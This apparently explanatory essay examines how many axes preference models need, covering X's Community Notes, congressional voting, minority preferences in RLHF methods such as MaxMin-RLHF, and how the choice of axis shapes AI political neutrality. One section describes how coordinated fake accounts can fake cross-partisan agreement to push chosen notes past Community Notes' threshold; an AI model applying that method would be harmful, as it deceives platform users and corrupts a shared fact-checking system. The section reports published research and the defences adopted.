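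So the axis usually matches the main divide, even though X developed it in the United States. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took the single axis as given. A model with one axis will capture the largest divide whether or not there are others, so their comparison can't show whether one axis is enough.

### Testing for a second axis

Andreou and Sirivianos refitted X's basic model with different numbers of axes. Their main dataset, from June 2026, has 212.9 million ratings that 1.07 million people gave to 2.33 million notes. X's public release shrank before they could test a third axis, so they ran the full comparison on 55.7 million ratings from July. For both datasets, they hid 2 per cent of the ratings and measured how well the model predicted them.

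| Number of axes | Error on hidden ratings, June data | Error on hidden ratings, July data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3759 | 0.3771 |
| 1 | 0.2936 | 0.3085 |
| 2 | 0.2784 | 0.2899 |
| 3 | not run | 0.2892 |

The error is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful). In the July data, one axis reduces the error by 0.069, a second reduces it by a further 0.019, and a third by less than 0.001. When the researchers hid five different random sets of ratings, the second axis always reduced the error by between 0.015 and 0.030.

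Judging axes by the share of variation each accounts for would have led to a different answer. Two axes split the variation evenly even when fitted to the shuffled ratings mentioned earlier, which are pure noise. So although three axes account for 36, 33 and 31 per cent of the variation among notes in the July data, these similar shares don't show that the third is almost as important as the others. In the real June data, two axes split the variation 57 to 43, which on its own would have been weak evidence for a second axis.

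The second axis might still have reflected what notes are about, or how controversial they are, instead of a difference between raters. To test this, the researchers removed all notes on COVID and Ukraine and learned raters' positions from eight other topics, such as immigration, guns and scams. They then held those positions fixed, used half of the COVID and Ukraine ratings to estimate the notes' positions, and predicted the other half.

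| Topic left out | Error with no axes | Error with one axis | Error with two axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID and vaccines | 0.3835 | 0.3348 | 0.2705 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.3831 | 0.3517 | 0.2822 |

For both topics, the second axis improved predictions more than the first did. When the researchers shuffled the second-axis positions among raters, the improvement disappeared. So people's ratings of notes on guns or immigration help predict their ratings of notes on vaccines in a way that a single axis doesn't capture. I find this more convincing than the overall reduction in error, because a model can't get this result by learning which notes are about vaccines.

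The meaning of the second axis is less certain. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret it as trust in institutions, such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Notes on COVID and Ukraine lie furthest out on it, while notes on immigration, the topic that most divides left from right, lie near its centre. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found hostility to elites mixed into X's single axis, which also fits this interpretation. Among people with at least 50 ratings, positions form two clusters on the left-right axis but spread continuously along the second.

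But nobody asked the raters whether they trust institutions. The second axis learned without COVID and Ukraine notes also correlates only weakly (0.26) with the one in the main analysis, so the transfer test is stronger evidence that raters differ in a second way than that the label is right. The axis may also partly reflect where raters live or what language they use, since X's grouping of raters by country, region or language accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in their positions on it.

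### Which notes go unpublished

To see what a single axis might miss, Andreou and Sirivianos took notes with at least 100 ratings, selected the fifth that least divided left from right, and grouped them by distance from the centre of the second axis. X had published 71.5 per cent of the group nearest the centre and 11.7 per cent of the group furthest from it. The minimum of 100 ratings makes the comparison fairer, because notes far out on the second axis attract fewer ratings and X rarely publishes a note without many. Without the minimum, the share published falls from 45.8 to 2.7 per cent.

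Andreou and Sirivianos find that, under the present rule, X wouldn't publish these notes even if its model had a second axis. Suppose half the raters on the left and half on the right trust institutions. Those who trust them rate a note 1, and everyone else rates it 0. The average rating is 0.5 on both sides, so the line on the left-right graph is flat at 0.5. With a general level of 0.2, the note's appeal is 0.3, which is too low for X to publish it. A second axis would let the model represent who likes the note, but the height at the centre would still be 0.5 and the appeal 0.3.

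The real notes follow this pattern. Among those that barely divide left from right, average appeal falls as second-axis disagreement grows, from 0.79 to 0.58 in the one-axis model and from 0.80 to 0.56 in the two-axis model. These figures aren't on the same scale as X's threshold of 0.40. Part of the drop may be because some of the notes are simply less helpful.

A single axis hides the reason for the low score. A note that everybody finds mediocre can get the same low score as one that half the raters love and half reject. With two axes, X could tell them apart and choose whether to require agreement across both divides, which would publish fewer notes than now, or across either, which would publish more. Andreou and Sirivianos leave that choice open. If the aim is to publish only what people on both sides of every major divide accept, leaving these notes out is right, and the fall to 11.7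 per cent is not evidence of a fault.

In principle, a single axis can also make the rule too lenient. Suppose nine in ten raters on each side of politics trust institutions. The line on the left-right graph is now flat at 0.9, so the note's appeal is 0.7 and it passes, although everybody who distrusts institutions rejects it. A model with a second axis would put the appeal back at 0.3. X introduced the rule to stop this kind of one-sided support. The similar appeal scores in the two models suggest that using a single axis doesn't distort scores much on average, but it could still distort them for particular notes.

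X is much less likely to publish notes that divide left-wing raters from right-wing ones. It published only 0.45 per cent of the notes that did this but barely divided raters on the second axis. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar problem when they compared election notes with all notes from the same weeks.

| Election | Election notes published | All notes published |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
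| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By contrast, X published 39 per cent of notes about scams and impersonation, which people on both sides want to know about. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that an accurate note can go unpublished just because one side dislikes it. Adding more axes wouldn't solve this, because the cause is the requirement for agreement. X could publish more of these notes by lowering its threshold, but it would also publish more one-sided ones.

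### How easily people can fake agreement

The rule works only if the people who appear to disagree really do. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes at X, studied how a coordinated group could fake disagreement. A rater's position depends entirely on their past ratings, so the group can give each of its accounts a different history by rating existing notes as it predicts someone at the desired position would. Once the accounts look like political opponents, the group uses them all to rate a chosen note helpful.

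In a simulation by Selvam and colleagues, 100 fake accounts rated 100 notes each and ended up spread from −0.4 to +0.4 on the axis. The researchers calculated that accounts in that range could push 7.0 per cent of real notes with below-median appeal over the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings per note. The figure rose to 10.7 per cent if the accounts could take any position from −1 to +1. They estimate that manipulating one note would cost about $30, nearly all of it for phone numbers to register the accounts.

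They also found that a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. Suppose all of a note's raters are near −0.5 and like it, and then a new rater at −1 rates it 0. The best-fitting line now rises steeply from left to right, so it's higher at the centre of the axis than before, and the note's appeal increases.

These results apply only to the core model, and the researchers did not test the attack on the live system. X also looks for accounts that rate suspiciously alike and checks whether a note still passes without its most active raters. In response to the study, it started recalculating scores using only ratings it had requested from contributors, and it blocks a note if the new score differs too much from the original. This makes the attack harder, since a group can't choose which notes X will ask its accounts to rate. The 10.7 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how many weak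 notes an attacker could publish today.

Honest raters can cause problems too. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated raters and notes. They found that the rule held back a substantial share of helpful notes and was very sensitive to rater bias.

Selvam and colleagues mention extra axes as a possible defence against manipulation, but warn that the model might then require agreement between people who differ only in their taste in tone, writing style or humour. The objection is fair, because X has no reason to require that a note appeal both to people who like jokes and to people who don't. The transfer test doesn't fully answer it, since a taste for blunt notes would also carry over from guns to vaccines. Such a taste would less easily explain why notes on COVID and Ukraine lie furthest out on the second axis. A survey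 of raters could settle the matter by comparing their trust in institutions with their positions on that axis.

### When one axis reflects the setting

Even if one axis predicts everything people do in a system, their views may vary along more than one. A single left-right axis predicts most votes in the US Congress. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), in *Polarization and Ideology*, tested whether this shows that members' preferences are one-dimensional. They simulated legislatures with a known number of preference dimensions, then analysed the resulting votes in the usual way. When the parties were polarised, the analysis produced misleading evidence that the number of dimensions was low.

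A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are two equally large parties, and views on taxes and immigration are unrelated within each. The parties' averages differ on both issues, however, by the same amount. If each average is a distance *c* from the centre and the spread (standard deviation) within a party is *s*, then the correlation between the two issues across the whole legislature, and the share of variation that one axis can cover, are

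$$\rho = \frac{c^2}{c^2+s^2}, \qquad \text{share} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

When *c* equals *s*, the correlation is 0.5 and one axis accounts for 75 per cent of the variation. If the parties move apart until *c* is three times *s*, the correlation rises to 0.9 and one axis accounts for 95 per cent. Yet once we know a member's party, knowing their view on taxes still doesn't help us predict their view on immigration.

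Pooling many issues can also make preferences appear to have fewer dimensions than they do. *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered* reports that votes often look one-dimensional across a whole Congress, but that most major bills and policy areas involve several dimensions. On Community Notes, Andreou and Sirivianos found that notes on immigration, elections and guns vary almost entirely along the left-right axis, while notes on Ukraine and Gaza vary about as much along a second axis. A model that uses only the left-right axis may therefore miss much of the disagreement about a war, even if it describes disagreement about immigration well.

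The number of dimensions also depends on which people are studied. Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026), in *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries*, combined surveys of 1.14 million people. In the United States, the correlation between people's social and economic views was 0.70, so one axis would cover 85 per cent of the variation in the two. In the median country the correlation was −0.015, so one axis would cover only about half, which is the minimum possible. The correlation was above 0.1 in only 19 of the 83 countries with enough data. Many countries had just one question on economic redistribution. Such rough measures make correlations look weaker than they are, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap with the United States.

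In the countries where social and economic views went together and the surveys had asked about interest in politics, the correlation was also stronger among people who were more interested. It was 0.12 in the least interested third and 0.36 in the most interested third. A company that tested its chatbot on politically engaged Americans could easily conclude, wrongly for most of its users, that one axis was enough.

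Community Notes contributors are volunteers, and the most active tenth supply 61.5 per cent of the ratings. About three quarters of all ratings concern political posts. This dataset is therefore likely to show more left-right division than a random sample of X's users discussing ordinary subjects would.

A system's rules may also change how people behave in it. Bertani and colleagues compared Community Notes before and after X dropped majority rule in 2022. Contributors' estimated positions became less clearly split into two camps, even among people active in both periods. A separate measure of how cleanly contributors divided into two opposing groups, based on how they rated one another's notes, fell from 0.74 to 0.65. But the share of negative interactions rose from 32 to 39 per cent, so contributors weren't simply getting along better.

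The study can't establish that the new rule caused these changes, because the platform was growing and changing at the same time. But the rule could plausibly have caused them by giving new contributors an incentive to rate less like partisans, since they have to match X's eventual decisions before they can write notes. Their ratings could then look less polarised even if nobody changed their mind.

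Developers can check for some of these effects by refitting a model on one topic, one country or one political camp at a time. In the two-party example, one axis accounts for 95 per cent of the variation across the legislature but only half of the variation within either party.

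## How one axis can erase a minority's concerns

A model with one axis can fit a population well on average and still miss everything that some users care about. Suppose a company asks 100 users about ten things its chatbot might do, and records +1 for approval, −1 for disapproval and 0 for indifference. Eighty users care only about eight political items, such as how the chatbot discusses taxes. Forty of them give the left-wing answer to all eight, and the other forty give the right-wing answer. The remaining twenty users belong to a small religious community and care only about the other two items, which are whether the chatbot should quote their scripture and whether it should answer questions about religious law. Ten want it to do both and ten want it to do neither.

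If we measure variation as the sum of squared answers, the political users contribute 80 × 8 = 640 units and the religious users 20 × 2 = 40. The best single axis runs from left to right and reproduces every political answer, so it explains 640 of the 680 units, or 94 per cent. But all twenty religious users sit at zero on this axis, so the model predicts that they are indifferent to everything. Adding a term for each item doesn't help, because each item's approvals and disapprovals cancel out.

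Religion is a minority dimension here, meaning a consideration that matters greatly to some users but accounts for little of the variation in the whole data. A second axis would capture it completely, but a developer who saw that this axis explained only 6 per cent of the variation might well leave it out. The figure is this low partly because the company asked religious users, who are a fifth of the population, about only two things they care about. If the questionnaire had eight religious items and two political ones, each axis would account for 160 units of variation.

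The example counts indifference as an answer. If users instead skip the items they don't care about, one axis can reproduce every recorded answer by placing ten religious users on the left and ten on the right. The model then predicts political views that the religious users don't have. Testing the model on held-out ratings wouldn't expose the mistake, since those ratings also come only from people who cared enough to answer.

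### Checking the fit user by user

When the company does record indifference, it can find the problem by calculating the share of each user's variation that the model explains, which is 100 per cent for eighty users and zero for twenty. Comparing men with women, or young users with old, could easily miss this, because the religious users may be spread evenly across those groups. It's safer to start with the users whom the model fits worst and look for what they have in common.

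A model may fit a group poorly because it lacks an axis the group needs or because the group's members answer erratically. Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Fair PCA*, found that principal component analysis (PCA) reproduced photographs of women's faces less accurately than men's, even when they sampled both equally. To separate neglected groups from groups that are hard to fit, they subtract from each group's error the error it would have if the same number of axes were fitted to that group alone. An axis fitted only to the religious users explains all their answers, so their entire error comes from sharing an axis with everybody else. An axis fitted only to erratic users would still predict their answers poorly, at least those the model hadn't seen.

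### Outvoted, unrepresented or treated as mistaken

Suppose sixty of the political users were on the left and twenty on the right. A chatbot that followed the majority would displease the twenty, but the model would still show where they stood and how many there were. They would be outvoted, but their answers would count as much as anyone else's and would prevail if enough people agreed with them.

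The religious users are unrepresented, because the axis and every prediction would stay the same if all twenty reversed their answers. Nobody outweighed them, since the other eighty don't care about scripture or religious law. A setting could give each of the twenty what they want without affecting anyone else, but the company's model shows no demand for such a setting.

A company can also treat a minority's disagreement as noise by recording only the majority's choice for each pair or by fitting a Bradley–Terry model.

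Only being outvoted resembles losing a fair vote, and the resemblance is limited because people who lose one vote can usually hope to win another. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that the same user may be in the minority on formality, detail and communication style. If 40 per cent of users are in the minority on each, and the tastes are unrelated, about 6 per cent are in the minority on all three.

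### MaxMin-RLHF

The best-known attempt to protect minorities in chatbot training comes from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They first prove a limit on what one reward model can do for a group *u*:

$$\lVert \phi^* - \phi_u^* \rVert \ge \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

The left side is the distance between the weights of the pooled reward model and the weights that fit the group itself. On the right, *η<sub>u</sub>* is the group's share of the data, *ε* measures how distinctive its preferences are, and *D* is a limit on the size of the features. With two groups, *ε* is the same for both, so an 80–20 split makes the guaranteed minimum distance four times as large for the minority as for the majority. Chakraborty and colleagues derive a similar bound on how far the trained chatbot falls short of the group's ideal.

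When groups want incompatible things, any shared chatbot must fall short for somebody. The theorem is presented as an impossibility result, but it doesn't show that a better shared chatbot exists.

Training a model on a single reward sometimes erases a minority's concerns. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews for two artificial groups. The majority (80 per cent) wanted positive reviews and hardly cared about length, while the minority wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority. Shorter positive reviews would have satisfied the minority with little effect on the majority.

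In a larger experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate two groups of users with different preferences. They varied the ratio of the groups and measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices. The last column shows the average of the two results, weighted by group size.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Accuracy for all users |
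|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Overall accuracy is almost the same at 10:1 as at 1:1, although accuracy for the minority has fallen by 28 points, to 42 per cent. A model with no information about a group's concerns would be right about half the time, so 42 per cent suggests that the two groups often wanted opposite things and the minority was outvoted.

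The proposed remedy has two stages. The first learns several reward models without knowing who belongs to which group:

1. Assign each user to the reward model that best predicts their choices.
2. Refit each reward model to its own users.
3. Repeat until the assignments stop changing.

In the experiments, this sorted every simulated user correctly after four rounds. The second stage trains one chatbot on all the reward models. Each training step finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the chatbot to raise it. This is called a max-min rule because it maximises the lowest group average.

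With the groups from the table, the resulting chatbot beat the untrained one in 57.5 per cent of comparisons judged by the majority's preferences and 60 per cent judged by the minority's. A chatbot trained on one reward with a 10:1 data ratio won 55 and 45 per cent. At 1:1 it won 56 and 52 per cent, so balancing the data produced almost half of the minority's improvement without any extra reward models. The test used only 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

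Later work found that the method works less well when a minority is very small. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review test with slightly different preferences. The minority's average score fell from 0.673 to 0.590 when its share of the data dropped from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. A chatbot trained on the true preferences scored 0.808. The max-min rule can help a group only if its reward model captures the group's preferences, and a tiny group supplies little data to train a separate model.

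Mukherjee and colleagues instead learn a few common traits from everyone's data and give each group its own weights on them. This raised the minority's score to 0.725 when the minority supplied 20 per cent of the data and to 0.687 when it supplied 1 per cent. On mathematics problems, where the minority wanted longer explanations, the method beat MaxMin-RLHF when the minority supplied 10 per cent of the data or less but did worse at 15 and 20 per cent. Sharing data helps most with tastes that groups have in common, but a concern unique to the minority still has to be learned from the minority's few ratings.

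Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, also report that separate reward models narrow the gap between groups, but their evidence is weak. They simulated 60 raters in three equal groups, so none was a majority, and their pooled model was right less than half the time.

### Heavier weights or another axis

MaxMin-RLHF learns several reward models, which adds dimensions, and trains for the worst-off group, which changes how much each group counts. Chakraborty and colleagues compared their method only with single-reward models, so their results don't show which change matters more. In the film-review test, averaging the two groups' rewards might also have worked, because shorter reviews were almost as good for the majority.

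If the company keeps one axis but counts each religious user several times, the best axis stays the same until each counts as much as sixteen political users. Beyond that point, it switches to religion, and the model predicts indifference for the other eighty users.

Samadi and colleagues' rule minimises the larger of the two groups' average losses. Here it would choose an axis that mixes politics with religion and explains 80 per cent of the political users' variation and 20 per cent of the religious users'. But this axis also wrongly predicts that political users care strongly about scripture (0.8 on a scale where 1 is a full opinion) and that religious users have faint political views (0.2). Two axes would reproduce everybody's answers exactly.

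In *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis*, Xu, Yang and Wood (2026) prove that, under a technical condition, protecting the worst-fitted group is equivalent to running ordinary PCA with different weights on the groups. They tried this with two axes on daily activity records from 6,055 people in four age groups. The loss fell from 291 to 237 for 6- to 17-year-olds, who had fitted worst, but rose by 18 to 24 for each of the other groups. Total error rose by only 0.05 per cent, so this is a good trade-off if the number of axes can't change.

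### When disagreement is treated as error

A developer can't add an axis for disagreement that has already been deleted from the data. For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual ratings behind two datasets previously released with only combined labels. Raters preferred different answers in 39 per cent of comparisons in one dataset and 24 per cent in the other, HelpSteer2, whose original release had left out comparisons with high disagreement.

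When the researchers examined samples of these disagreements, more than three quarters involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request. Errors in the answers contributed to 14 per cent of cases in one dataset and 24 per cent in the other. A reward model trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores still scored two answers almost as far apart when raters were divided as when they agreed. On a five-point scale, the average gap was 1.57 points when raters agreed and 1.34 points when some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other.

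Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected many more opinions on each answer. They gathered 31,250 judgments of answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, with 25 people judging each answer or pair of answers. They compared the average human ratings with scores from six leading reward models and found that the two agreed less closely on answers that divided the raters. Part of the drop may be statistical, because answers that divide people tend to have similar averages, which leaves less variation for a model to track. Even a perfect match with the average wouldn't show who liked which answer.

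Keeping every rater's answers doesn't help if the system averages them again at the end. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained classifiers to label social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal. A classifier trained on majority labels was 69 per cent accurate overall, but 80 per cent accurate on posts whose raters agreed and 58 per cent on the rest. When the researchers instead used a separate output for each of 106 raters and averaged the outputs to reach a verdict, accuracy on disputed posts fell to 55 per cent. The study tested classifiers rather than reward models, and it counted the majority's label as correct.

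The same dataset recorded which words led each rater to a decision. When raters disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, those who chose different labels had highlighted much the same words as those who chose the same one. They had apparently read the posts the same way but set different thresholds for calling them hateful, so their disagreement is hard to explain as carelessness.

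Some researchers still have reasons to discount strong dissent. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains reward models for cultural minorities but gives less weight to a minority rater's choice the more it conflicts with a model of the global population. It argues, among other things, that a large conflict is more likely to reflect a mistake.

Whether a minority's dissenting answers are mostly genuine or mostly errors depends on how common genuine dissent is. Suppose raters record the opposite of what they mean 10 per cent of the time. If 30 per cent of the minority really disagree with the global view on some question, about 79 per cent of the dissenting answers are genuine. If only 2 per cent disagree, about 16 per cent are. We can't tell from the global model which case we are in, and in the first, the method suppresses the minority's views on the questions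 where they are most distinctive.

Asking people the same question twice is a better test of whether their disagreement is noise. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many raters have no settled opinion and make one up when asked. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. So some disagreement is noise, and giving it an axis would be a mistake. But raters who consistently disagree with the majority pass this test, because it measures whether raters agree with themselves.

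### Which minority concerns should count

No finite model can keep every concern, and one that tried would overfit. That doesn't mean a company should drop whatever accounts for the least variation, because what accounts for the least depends on what the company chose to ask, as the questionnaire example showed. The company could keep an axis if it clearly improves predictions of new answers for some identifiable set of users, even if it barely changes average accuracy across all users. This supports adding dimensions, but only where there are enough data to learn them.

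Another objection is that some minority preferences deserve no weight, such as a wish for the chatbot to insult a particular ethnic group. But a company can represent a preference without satisfying it, and can then refuse it openly and explain why. Dropping small dimensions is a worse way to exclude bigotry, because it also removes harmless religious concerns and keeps any prejudice that is popular enough. A personalised chatbot might use the extra axis to give bigots what they want, but that is a reason to limit which preferences get weight, not to use fewer axes.

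The objection to max-min rules is stronger. Suppose policy A gives 99 per cent of users a value of 1 and the rest 0.40, while policy B gives the 99 per cent 0.42 and the rest 0.41. A max-min rule selects B, so 99 per cent of users lose more than half the value they would get under A so that the rest can gain 0.01. Giving priority to the worst-off is plausible when they lack something essential, such as medical information they can understand, but much less plausible for a chatbot's tone.

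Max-min rules also need information that comparisons don't provide. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that, among rules that combine the groups' rewards for each answer separately, only a weighted sum gives the same result for every set of rewards that fits the data equally well. Suppose one group's rewards are 3 for answer A and 1 for answer B, and another group's are 0 and 1. The lowest reward is 0 under A and 1 under B, so max-min picks B. Now add 5 to both of the second group's rewards. The Bradley–Terry predictions stay the same, but the lowest reward is now 3 under A and 1 under B, so max-min picks A. Shirali and colleagues recommend maximising the average reward across users instead.

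A defender of max-min could avoid this problem by borrowing Samadi and colleagues' idea and comparing each group's reward with the best that group could get. In the example, the first group loses nothing under A and the second loses 1, while under B the first loses 2 and the second loses nothing. The rule then picks A, whatever constant we add. The rule still gives a tiny group as much influence as a huge one, and a group could gain by exaggerating its losses.

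In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead propose a method that gives each group's favourite answer a probability that reflects the group's size, and limits how far a group can raise that probability by misreporting its preferences. No group can guarantee its favourite unless it is the entire population.

Averages, max-min rules and proportional shares all weigh preferences that a model already contains. None of them would help the twenty religious users while the model has only a left-right axis, because the model predicts that these users have no preference between any two answers, and giving more weight to a preference of zero has no effect.

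## Who chooses the axis

An axis that leaves out religion doesn't work for users who care about religion. Even when all users have a view on the options, whoever chooses the axis can use that choice to determine which option wins.

Suppose users differ in how much opinion and how much background information they want from a chatbot, each on a scale from 0 to 10. They form three equal blocs, and the company is considering each bloc's ideal as the default.

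| Bloc and its ideal default | Opinion | Background | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If the company orders users by how much opinion they want, the median user is B. If it orders them by how much background they want, the median is A. If it adds the two numbers and calls the sum "how forthcoming the chatbot is", the median is C. Each result is possible with honest answers and a correct count, and in each case the median beats both rivals when users vote by distance along the chosen axis.

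Now suppose that people actually prefer the default nearest to their ideal on a map with both dimensions. A and B are about 7.1 apart, and C is about 11.2 from each of them, so blocs A and B both rank C last. In head-to-head votes, C loses to each of the others by two to one, while A and B tie because bloc C is indifferent between them. Choosing between the first two axes therefore only breaks a tie, but choosing the third gives everybody the default that two thirds like least. On that axis, bloc A is at 5, closer to C (10) than to B (15), so the company would wrongly conclude that bloc A prefers C to B.

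The company could also weight the two dimensions unequally, which tilts the axis. A is the median along about 40 per cent of the axis's possible directions, B along another 40 per cent, and C along the remaining 20 per cent.

The list of options matters as much as the axis. A fourth default with a moderate amount of both, at (5, 5), would beat each of A, B and C by two to one. It also lies at the median of all three axes in the table. But the company can't choose it, whichever axis it uses, if nobody there thinks of it.

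### Heresthetic

The political scientist William Riker coined the word "heresthetic" for the art of winning by restructuring a choice. In *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, Riker (1984) contrasts it with rhetoric, which changes people's minds by argument. Someone using heresthetic sets up the situation so that people accept the outcome willingly, for example by controlling the order of votes or changing the dimension along which people see an issue.

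Riker's main case is the choice of how to elect the president, which the Constitutional Convention debated on and off through the summer of 1787. Virginia's plan, the original proposal, had the national legislature elect the president. The state delegations, with one vote each, first approved this eight to two. Opponents such as Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania wanted a president who didn't depend on the legislature, but they didn't have enough votes.

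In July James McClurg of Virginia moved that the president serve "during good behavior", which in practice meant for life. Four states voted for this, although James Madison later wrote that no more than three or four delegates really wanted it. Riker thinks the motion was a manoeuvre to make the Virginia plan look worse. The argument was that a president elected by the legislature would have to court its members if he could run again, so the delegates would have to either ban re-election or accept a president for life.

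On 24 August John Rutledge of South Carolina, who wanted the legislature to elect the president, made the decisive change by moving that its two houses vote together in a joint ballot. The small states had won equal representation in the Senate five weeks earlier, and a joint ballot would let the larger House outvote it. The motion passed by seven states to four, but it turned a question about the president's independence into one about large states against small ones. Morris immediately proposed that the people choose electors, and lost by only one vote, with New Jersey and Connecticut now on his side. A vote on using electors of some kind then tied.

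A week later the Convention referred the question to a committee of mostly Morris's allies. They proposed the electoral college, which gave small states extra weight and let electors meet in their own states. The proposal passed by nine states to two.

According to Riker, Rutledge's motion created a majority cycle. Election by the two houses separately had beaten electors in July, the joint ballot beat separate voting in August, and electors tied with the joint ballot. Without the motion, Riker argues, election by the legislature would probably have survived. The cycle isn't quite complete, because one of its three votes was a tie, and the votes were a month apart with somewhat different delegates. Riker also infers much of Morris's planning from the order of the motions. Still, the episode suggests that heresthetic can backfire, since Rutledge brought the second dimension back into the debate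 to help the large states and thereby helped to defeat the method of election he wanted.

### Six choices that shape an axis

An AI company makes at least six choices that can have similar effects, often without anyone intending them.

Somebody has to decide which prompts and answers to compare, and they can change the result by leaving out the default at (5, 5) or by choosing prompts with a different tone. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had 7,434 Americans rate chatbot answers on 20 political issues, and found that people approved less of answers to emotionally charged questions. A company could therefore improve its figures by testing calmer questions. Users would be unlikely to notice, since they don't see the test prompts or the answers the company never considered.

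The company also decides whose opinions define the axis. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study that compared about 148,000 AI-written texts on 107 issues with the positions of Sweden's parliamentary parties before the 2026 election. Five of the six models usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics. The exception was xAI's Grok, which stood out on migration, crime and gender. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that in the United States, a Washington Post analysis found that ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments. The two studies used different tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable. But the centre of one country's politics can be on the left of another's, and users can't tell from an answer which country's centre the company had in mind.

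Before a computer can fit an axis, it must represent answers as numbers. Wojtowicz and colleagues used a ready-made encoder that turns each option into a list of 4,096 numbers. The encoder influenced their axes twice, because they used distances between encodings to select which pairs of options a language model would suggest reasons for, and later to locate each named axis among the 4,096 numbers. If an encoder gives almost the same numbers to a sincere answer and a sarcastic one, an axis built on it will separate them poorly. Users might notice that the system keeps misjudging what they like but would have no way to trace this to the encoder.

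The number of factors has effects that are just as hard to see from outside. Community Notes uses only one factor, which can hide the reason for a note's low score, and someone reading X couldn't tell. Researchers could find the second axis only because X publishes the ratings.

The names of the axes are much easier for users to notice, and users can object to a loaded one. One of the film axes that Wojtowicz and colleagues obtained from a language model runs from "Emotionally Neutral" to "Highly Emotional". The example at the low end is the 2008 parody *Meet the Spartans*, and the example at the high end is *The Color Purple*. The typical viewer at the high end "seeks transformative storytelling". Few people would want to be at the other end of an axis described like that. If the same axis ran from "fun" to "heavy", some might place themselves differently. This matters in a system that lets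 users correct its guesses, because users respond to the names.

The last choice is which question raters answer. When Stray and colleagues replaced an answer that took the rater's side with one that gave both sides, agreement with "I approve of this AI response" fell by about 8 per cent on average, while agreement with "This AI response is fair" fell by 2 per cent at most. A company could use the second question to argue that balance has no downside, or the first to justify taking sides. Raters who see only one question can't know what result the other would have produced.

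### Neutrality between sides

Some definitions of political neutrality build in an axis by assuming that each issue has sides. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes that on a controversial topic a chatbot should give the answer with "maximum equal approval". As many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage should be the same on every side. The aim is an information source that people on opposing sides can trust.

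Stray and colleagues later made this precise for two sides. Let *s*<sub>1</sub>(*y*) and *s*<sub>2</sub>(*y*) be the two sides' approval of answer *y*. First discard every answer that some other answer beats on one side without doing worse on the other. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier, *P*. The neutral answer is then

$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in P} |s_1(y) - s_2(y)|$$

It is the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides. The study's average approval scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, show why the definition needs both steps.

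| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, a paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's default and GPT's two-paragraph answer are equally balanced, but both sides prefer the two-paragraph answer, so Grok's isn't on the frontier. On 12 of the 20 issues, the two-paragraph answer was the most neutral of the eight tested. That is encouraging, because people who disagree about abortion or guns might not have liked the same answer.

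The definition still depends on who is on which side. Stray and colleagues avoided a single left-right axis by choosing a "canonical question" for each issue and dividing people by their answers. For gun control they found three standard survey questions: whether it is more important to protect gun rights or control gun violence, whether people favour stricter gun laws, and whether it is more important to protect the right to own guns or to control gun ownership. They preferred the third, partly because 39 surveys had used it, and reworded it as a choice between stricter gun control and broad Second Amendment rights.

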